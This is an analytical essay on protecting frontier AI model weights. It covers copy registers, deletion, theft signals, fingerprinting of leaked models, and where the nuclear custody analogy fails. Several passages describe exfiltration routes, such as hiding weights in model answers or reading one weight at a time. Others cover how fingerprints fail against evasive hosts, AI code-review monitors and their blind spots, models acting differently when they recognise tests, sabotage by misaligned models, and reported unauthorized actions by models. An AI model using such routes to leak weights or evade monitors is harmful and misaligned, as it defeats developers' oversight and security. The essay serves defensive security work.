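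The definition is weakest on distillation, since a distilled model may lose the developer as much business as a stolen one. But a customer could make one without access to the weights, so a register couldn't track it. For partial copies, the developer has to choose a threshold, and RAND's doubts about 1 percent make that a reasonable starting point.

Some of these cases produce far more copies than the 13 in the example. A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every hour makes 2,160 of them. A busy service might load and unload hundreds of copies a day as demand changes. The developer could keep separate accounts for stored and loaded copies, and have the software that starts the servers maintain the account of loaded copies.

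### How a register could work

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already commits developers who sign it to keeping a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). They must also set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. Signing is optional, because developers may comply with the underlying law in other ways. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing that law for these models on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

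A list of locations can miss copies, since one server might hold three. The central inventory in RAND's table of controls covers "production ML models", which would leave out checkpoints and research copies. A fuller entry would give the copy's hash, the model it descends from, its location, the person responsible for it, who approved it, and a date by which it must be deleted or renewed.

These controls don't work if researchers can copy the weights wherever they like. At SL2, RAND accepts that untracked copies may exist, but requires the developer either to block improper copies or to search the network for them regularly. At SL3, the weights may be stored in only a few centrally managed places, and employees can't simply make another copy. This works better for weights than for research ideas, which also exist in conversations and in people's heads, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point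 out.

Suppose a research team needs a copy in a second data center:

1. The team states the purpose, the destination and how long it needs the copy.
2. Several people approve the request. For full copies RAND wants one of them to be a senior executive, such as the head of information security, and wants the number of copies fixed in advance.
3. A copying service, which alone has permission to write weights to storage, makes the copy and registers it. If it can't update the register, it doesn't make the copy.
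4. Every night a scan compares the files on the company's machines with the register.
5. On the expiry date the service deletes the copy and records the deletion, unless someone has renewed the approval.

An executive can't approve 2,160 checkpoints one by one, so a training run would need a standing approval that limits where it saves them and how many it keeps.

RAND would let at most 20 people make copies, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them with limited output. If each person has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one compromised person is 18 percent in a group of 20 and 63 percent in a group of 100. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

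Anthropic uses the cloud provider's policy tools to enforce its ban on storing weights outside the company's perimeter. This should stop an engineer from sending a checkpoint to a personal cloud account, but it doesn't limit or count the copies inside the perimeter. A register isn't on the list of notable controls, though Anthropic may well have one.

The weak point of the design is step 3, because any program that can read the weights can also copy them, whether or not it uses the copying service. RAND gives the example of a program that returns one weight at a time, which looks harmless but gives the whole model to anyone who runs it often enough. RAND therefore wants approved interfaces between people and the weights, and notes that much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives full access instead. A developer that kept using that software would have little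 control over copying, even if its register looked in order.

### Proving that a copy is gone

The register also has to record deletions correctly. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes disposal among its principles. TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice* summarizes the principle as securely disposing of training data or a model after transferring or sharing ownership.

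Staff can destroy a copy by shredding its drive in front of witnesses, which is convincing but expensive. They can also destroy the only key to an encrypted copy, but the witnesses then need to know that nobody had copied the key. This is the most practical method in a rented data center, where the provider's systems may have made backups that the developer can't see. If the provider wants to reuse a drive and must prove that it has been erased, an inspector can fill the entire drive with fresh random numbers and read them back. If the drive returns all of them, it has no room left for the weights, provided that it has no hidden capacity and can't fetch the numbers from somewhere else.

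Each of these methods proves only what happened to one drive or one key. They can't show that nobody copied the weights beforehand, just as Walker's punctual shredding of key cards didn't reveal that he had photographed them. Under the EU code, a developer's duty to protect a model ends once it has published the weights or securely deleted them, so a mistaken record of deletion could leave a surviving copy without protection. The best remedy is to keep fewer copies for less time. Copies loaded into memory are easier to erase, because the code allows decryption only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

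### Signals of a theft

Since a theft causes no shortage, the developer has to look for signs of the copying itself, most obviously in access logs. RAND requires these logs even at SL1, and at SL2 it also requires that nobody can edit them.

Servers read the weights whenever they start, so a read is not suspicious in itself. But the developer can balance reads instead of copies, by comparing the number of reads in the log with the number expected. Suppose yesterday 40 servers started, two approved research jobs ran, and the backup software made one copy. If each of these read the file once, the log should show 43 reads. If it shows 44, somebody has to explain the extra one. This check can detect a theft that balancing copies misses, provided everything reads from the central store.

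The register fails if a program loads the weights for a legitimate reason and then passes them on, because the log shows only the expected read. The developer then needs traffic records, and limits on outbound data to slow the transfer. A patient thief could also hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to estimate how likely it is that the real model produced each token honestly, which gives an upper bound on the data hidden in the answers. Suppose the bound were one hidden bit per 100 tokens and the service wrote a trillion tokens a day. Stealing two terabytes would take 1,600 days, or 100 days if the thief first compressed the weights 16-fold. The method does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior.

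Decoys produce fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to open one. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens the file. If a thief finds nine decoys and one real copy and picks at random, there is a 90 percent chance of an alarm. An insider who knows which copy is real will take that one, which may be why many of RAND's experts thought decoys ineffective. RAND therefore wants most employees not to know which decoys are in use. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) states that Anthropic uses decoys in its security program, but Tracebit sells decoys.

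A developer can also put a canary token, a hidden marker that raises an alert when someone uses the file, in the real file. NVIDIA has shown how to add one to models saved in Pickle, a common Python format. The token could give a warning after the file has left the building, but not from a machine with no internet connection. Pickle files can run code when someone opens them, so a cautious developer may prefer a safer format and do without the token.

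### Recognizing a leaked model

If a suspiciously good model appears elsewhere, it might be a copy of the developer's model or resemble it only by coincidence. Researchers are working on fingerprints that could show which. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint is supposed to stay recognizable when someone alters the model.

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, divides model fingerprints into those based on weights, internal activity, and behavior. To check a weight-based fingerprint, the developer needs the suspect model's weights, which it will have only if the thief publishes them or a court orders their release. Checking a behavioral fingerprint only requires asking the suspect model questions.

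In recent tests, fingerprints have held up fairly well against ordinary changes to a model. The method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gave a similarity close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested, while the scores from two methods based on the weights dropped clearly for some of them. *FNF* (2026) describes a fingerprint that can recognize weights even after someone has repackaged them in a model with different dimensions. Developers can also insert fingerprints, and in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) these survived compression to fewer bits and, in most models, fine-tuning.

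*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by how they refuse requests. The method was highly accurate on 76 models derived from others, and it still worked after fine-tuning and merging. It worked less well when someone had broken the model's safety training. This is a serious limitation for identifying stolen weights, because removing the refusals is one of the first things many thieves would do.

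Few of these tests involved an opponent who was trying to avoid recognition. Nasery and colleagues tested ten recent fingerprints against a dishonest host who has the weights and lets the developer only ask the model questions. Every check failed for eight of the fingerprints, and 94 and 65 percent of checks failed for the other two. The model remained useful to the host's customers. These results don't apply to fingerprints that the developer checks directly on the weights. But a developer shouldn't count on identifying a stolen model that a competent thief offers only as an online service, and it will have nothing to check if the thief uses the model in secret.

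Fingerprints work against careless copiers. In 2024, Llama3-V's developers withdrew the model after outsiders used its behavior to show that it was derived from another team's model.

A mark inside the weights could also help find the source of a leak. Brown and colleagues compared three defenses against theft and preferred this one, which they call forensic watermarking, because they judged it cheap and "reasonably robust". If the developer gave each registered copy a slightly different mark, it could trace a leaked model to the data center or customer it came from. Each copy would then have its own hash, which the register can easily record.

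A fingerprint match still needs supporting evidence. Researchers often report how many derived models a fingerprint identifies when it also wrongly matches 1 percent of unrelated ones. At that rate, a developer that checked 5,000 unrelated public models would get about 50 false matches.

Fingerprints may be most useful on the developer's own network. The nightly scan can read the files there, so it can use fingerprints based on the weights, and most stray copies belong to researchers who weren't trying to hide them. A fingerprint could also find a fine-tuned or compressed version that someone left on a server and forgot to register, which a hash would miss because it finds only exact duplicates.

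## Where the nuclear analogy fails for digital weights

A register of weight copies can still balance after a theft, because copying leaves nothing missing. Nuclear custody depends on several other conditions that people seldom mention because they are obviously true of warheads.

The argument for borrowing nuclear rules goes roughly as follows. Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, and strict custody probably deserves much of the credit. Frontier model weights would also be dangerous in the wrong hands, so AI developers should guard them in a similar way. But the nuclear rules work partly because:

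1. people seldom need access to a weapon;
2. everyone who handles one is a human being;
3. a thief has to possess a weapon to benefit from it;
4. the owner can recover a lost weapon, or at least contain the damage;
5. the owner can afford to wait while people carry out the checks.

None of these is fully true of weights, though a developer can make up for some of them by changing the control.

### Access is constant

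A warhead can sit in a bunker for months without anyone touching it. A server reads the weights every time it starts.

Suppose a developer's servers load weights 5,000 times a day and a person needs two minutes to approve each load. Approvals would take about 167 person-hours a day, which would require seven approvers on duty at all times, working without breaks. If a power failure restarted 2,000 servers at once, those seven people would need nine and a half hours to get them all running again.

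The approvals would also be nearly worthless. At 5,000 loads a day, the approvers would see about 1.8 million requests a year. If one of those was an attempted theft, and they wrongly refused one legitimate request in 1,000, they would make about 1,800 mistaken refusals for one chance to stop it, and most of them would have stopped reading the requests long before it came.

The best reply is to approve the software and the route once, and keep people for the exceptions. Suppose the developer releases 20 new versions of its loading software a week, with two engineers spending two hours each on every version, and staff make ten unusual requests a day that take 15 minutes each:

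| | Approve every load | Approve releases and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per week | 35,000 | 90 |
| Attention per decision | 2 minutes | 4 person-hours for a release, 15 minutes for an exception |
| Person-hours per week | 1,167 | 98 |

The second method takes about a twelfth of the labor and gives people time to think. Anthropic seems to do something like this, since its two-party control covers "any employee" who needs access to weights but does not cover the servers. The Navy does something similar when it leaves a key loaded in an unattended station and requires two people only when somebody handles it.

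However, a mistaken approval does more damage under this method. If two technicians miss something at a warhead, the mistake happens once, but approved loading software with a flaw would run 35,000 times in the following week. A cautious developer would therefore try each new version on a few servers first and make sure it could withdraw approval quickly.

### Many of the actors are programs

Unlike a technician, a service account (the login that a program uses) can be in many places at once, because one program may run in thousands of copies. It also has no past that investigators can check and cannot go to prison.

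Ordinary programs are fairly easy to fit into custody rules. A developer can give each one its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and make a named employee responsible for it. Reviewers can also learn a good deal about what a program will do by reading its code. AI agents are harder to fit in because they decide what to do as they run. Approving an agent is more like approving a person, and the nuclear two-person rule doesn't let even a trusted person work alone.

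Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's article on the company's August 2026 risk report. When someone reviews that code as the second person, the first is therefore usually a model.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains no measures specific to misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend. Later versions will probably include some, but Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against states to provide much of the same protection. This seems right for theft, since a cap on outbound data works the same way whoever is sending it. It is less convincing for sabotage, because a model may do harm by changing code it has permission to write.

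### Can an AI reviewer be the second person?

In May 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up checks of small updates to already-approved changes. The aim was to add security without slowing engineers down much. By February 2026 a Claude model was checking changes alongside the human reviewers rather than replacing them.

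A reviewer counts as the second person under a nuclear rule only if they can recognize and stop a wrong act and have passed a screening. The check is also worth little if the reviewer is likely to fail for the same reason as the person under review.

AI reviewers are probably good at recognizing wrong acts, and they don't tire over a day of reviewing changes. The monitor that Anthropic runs on its coding agents caught 91 percent of subtle attacks in its main test. It also caught all 37 attacks in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute, 98 percent of 46 in another set, and all five in a set of real transcripts that researchers had edited by hand. Five is too few to prove much, because a monitor that caught only 55 percent of attacks would still catch all five about one time in 20. In related work, Anthropic reported in October that an automated system for testing its biological-weapons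 filters had matched or beaten the best human tester in all 24 comparisons. The system took a day or two, while the human testers had weeks to months.

A developer can easily give a reviewing model the power to block a change, but it has to choose to do so. Before publishing its August risk report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, messages and code and asked it to look for omissions and misstatements. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes, began by declaring its conflict of interest, and made three criticisms, one of which was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them. It said two deserved more detailed treatment than it had had time for, but published the report anyway. The review was useful and unusually open, but the model was only an adviser, whereas a technician's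 partner at a missile site has the authority to stop the job.

Developers can screen a model more thoroughly than they can screen any employee, because they can put it in the same situation thousands of times and study its internal activity. These tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. thezvi argues that Anthropic underestimates this problem.

AI reviewers do worst on independence. In the same commentary, thezvi says Anthropic accidentally trained several models on transcripts it had meant to exclude. The company now suspects that all its production models with knowledge from after December 2024 were trained on at least some of them. If those transcripts did any harm, it could affect both the Claude model that writes a change and the one that reviews it.

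Suppose an AI reviewer misses 9 percent of bad changes and a tired human misses 30 percent. If they fail independently, both miss only 2.7 percent. If the developer replaces the human with another Claude model that has the same blind spots, the figure stays close to 9 percent. A mediocre human reviewer can therefore catch more of the first reviewer's misses than a second excellent model from the same family. A model from another company might also be more independent, but using it would expose the developer's most sensitive code to a competitor's product.

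For now, AI reviewers should read everything and be able to block a change, but a developer shouldn't count them toward the two people it requires for code that can read or move weights. The developer would need to keep that code small to avoid overloading its human reviewers.

### Getting the capability without the weights

Someone who can query a model already has much of what a thief would want from its weights. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web, they used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took any weights, so perfect custody of the weights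 would have made no difference.

A larger gap on the same platforms involved no intrusion. For eleven months, about 50,000 people who rated and tested models for Anthropic had access without those filters. Outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. Anthropic later searched all 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on a model's weights. That limit is sensible, but it does little to reduce the risk from 50,000 people talking to the model.

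Distillation goes further, because the outsider ends up with a model of their own. Training one model on another's answers is a standard technique, and developers often use it on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes covert campaigns against Claude that the company attributes to Chinese AI developers, and gives figures for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
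|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

If the average exchange was 2,000 tokens of four bytes each, the Alibaba campaign collected about 1.2 terabytes of text. That is more than half the size of the two-terabyte weight file in earlier examples. An egress limit couldn't have prevented the collection, because the service exists to send answers to customers.

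Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Anthropic competes with these companies and has reason to stress the harm, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved. But it is hard to dispute that distillation transfers abilities, since developers use it on their own models.

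Defenders of strict custody can reply that weights matter most when outsiders can't query the model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Theft is one of the few remaining ways to obtain such a model, and it provides the whole model at once. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic's best public model, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A developer therefore has to protect access to all the models it offers, including old ones. Thiergart and colleagues accept part of this, since they list a model's outputs among the assets to protect.

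No vault can protect research insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most important ones are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, performance that costs $100 million in computing today would cost $12.5 million in two years, so a competitor with the right ideas could rebuild a model without stealing it.

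Training insights are like nuclear weapon designs, which states protect through secrecy rather than custody. A thief needs fissile material to use a stolen design, and chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen insight. Stolen weights are usable immediately, while an insight takes more work but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

To protect insights against the most capable states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would confine the work to approved sites, restrict travel, and possibly have researchers live on site. The 20 experts they consulted disagreed about whether the benefit of such measures outweighed the burden in a particular company. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be very burdensome, and those who stressed the burden mostly accepted that the security was needed.

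### A recovered file is still lost

When the crew at Barksdale found the six warheads, the Air Force had them back and nobody else had a copy. The United States even recovered the missile parts that had spent 17 months in Taiwan, although it couldn't take back anything people had learned by examining them.

Police who find stolen uranium can weigh it and compare the result with what is missing. Nuclear material isn't always recovered, and nobody has established where all the uranium missing from the plant at Apollo went. If police seize a drive of stolen weights, a hash can confirm that the file is genuine, but no test can show that it is the only copy. If a thief made ten copies and investigators had a 90 percent chance of finding each one, they would find all ten only about 35 percent of the time, and they still wouldn't know whether there were more.

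A developer still has a few ways to contain a theft. If the thief took only encrypted weights, protecting or destroying the key keeps them useless. If the weights were readable, the developer's best chance is to stop the transfer before it finishes. If an outbound limit stretches the theft over 18.5 days, a security team that cuts the connection within 4.4 hours leaves the thief with less than 1 percent of the weights, which RAND doubts would be of much use. During the fifth day, or sooner with compression, the thief would reach a quarter of the weights, which could be dangerous. Fast detection therefore matters much more for weights than for a warhead, which the owner might recover weeks later.

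Once thieves have the whole file, the developer can only make it harder to use. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run the stolen model, which would hinder a criminal gang but not a government with its own data centers. The theft matters less commercially as competitors catch up, but the danger may last longer, because a model that can help someone make a weapon will still be able to do so when better models exist.

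API access is much easier to take back than a copy of the weights. Anthropic contained the contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web, though it couldn't retrieve the answers they had already received. When a partner needs to use a model, a developer should therefore prefer to provide access rather than a copy.

### The price of waiting

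An hour spent checking a stored warhead's serial numbers costs little more than an hour's wages, because the warhead earns no revenue. Similar checks on model weights also cost a company revenue if they idle its servers, and a research team slowed by them may fall behind its competitors.

AI companies can stop work when they consider the reason serious enough. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models had taken unauthorized actions or raised similar concerns, and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. But strict custody, unlike a temporary pause, slows people down every day. If working on an isolated network made research 10 percent slower, the delay would add up to more than 36 days every year, compared with 14 days for a single two-week pause.

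The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, and there is little public evidence for a better estimate. Anthropic gave no figure when it reported on its prototype isolated environments in October 2026. It seems more optimistic about timing than it was in May, when it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the one or two years in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had looked into the systems that would take longest to change and planned to run models in isolation soon.

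This is progress, but it doesn't fully answer the doubt from May. Running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research in isolation, as RAND also concluded in August. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its target date for the broadest security goal, hardening its internal systems, is July 2027. The models that most need protection might therefore exist some months before that work is finished.

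The SL5 Task Force tries to avoid the problem by separating preparation from use. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to start now on the slow parts, such as shielded buildings and secure chips. A developer that does so pays for construction but doesn't restrict its researchers' work until it decides to isolate them. Isolation should then take no more than six months. They have in mind a company that has almost automated its own AI research, so it would lose less than others by cutting its outside connections. It might also have fewer human researchers for the isolation to slow down.

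This plan has two problems. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise the draft considerably, so a company that builds now might build to the wrong specification. The plan also relies on the company to accept a slowdown just when being ahead of its competitors seems most valuable. If research is moving several times faster by then, even six months may be too long. Preparing early still seems better than not preparing, because the company would have a secure building if it needed one and could leave it unused otherwise.

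Training one model at several sites is the hardest case, and the task force hasn't solved it. A training run that would take 90 days with its chips divided equally between two sites would take 180 days if the weights had to stay at one of them. If couriers instead carried updates both ways every day, a 90-day run would involve 180 deliveries, each with its own checks and signatures. Nobody knows whether training would work well with only one exchange a day. A developer could avoid the problem by building one site large enough for the whole run, but would have to decide to do so years in advance.

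### What the state supplies

Nuclear custody depends on powers that only a government has. Officers at missile launch centers had authority to shoot a saboteur. Investigators can check an applicant against intelligence files. Someone who steals plutonium faces prosecution under laws written for nuclear material. A company with model weights can dismiss an employee, sue, and ask prosecutors to bring charges under general laws on trade secrets and computer crime.

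Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but they aren't sure it is enough. Anthropic (2026) made a similar admission in February, when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had introduced its ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost, but thought the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. As evidence, it cited RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

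RAND's August report has made that judgment partly out of date. But its good news is mostly about technology, which a company can buy, unlike access to a government's files on foreign intelligence officers.

Anthropic responded by separating the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. This is more honest than promising something it can't deliver, but it doesn't close the gap. thezvi objects that the company has an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and still protects its weights only to the ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover state attackers, who would presumably want that model most.

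A government could help protect the weights without owning them. Private companies in the United States already hold weapons-usable uranium under federal rules and must report large unexplained losses. A regulator could similarly require developers to report any unexplained copy of their weights, and a government agency could vet the people who have custody of them.

Requiring government clearances for the people who guard model weights would limit whom AI developers could hire for the job, because American clearances normally go only to citizens and developers recruit worldwide. A government that decides who may guard the weights would also gain some control over them, and it may want to use the models in ways that the developer would refuse. Nuclear custody avoids this conflict because the government already owns the weapons.
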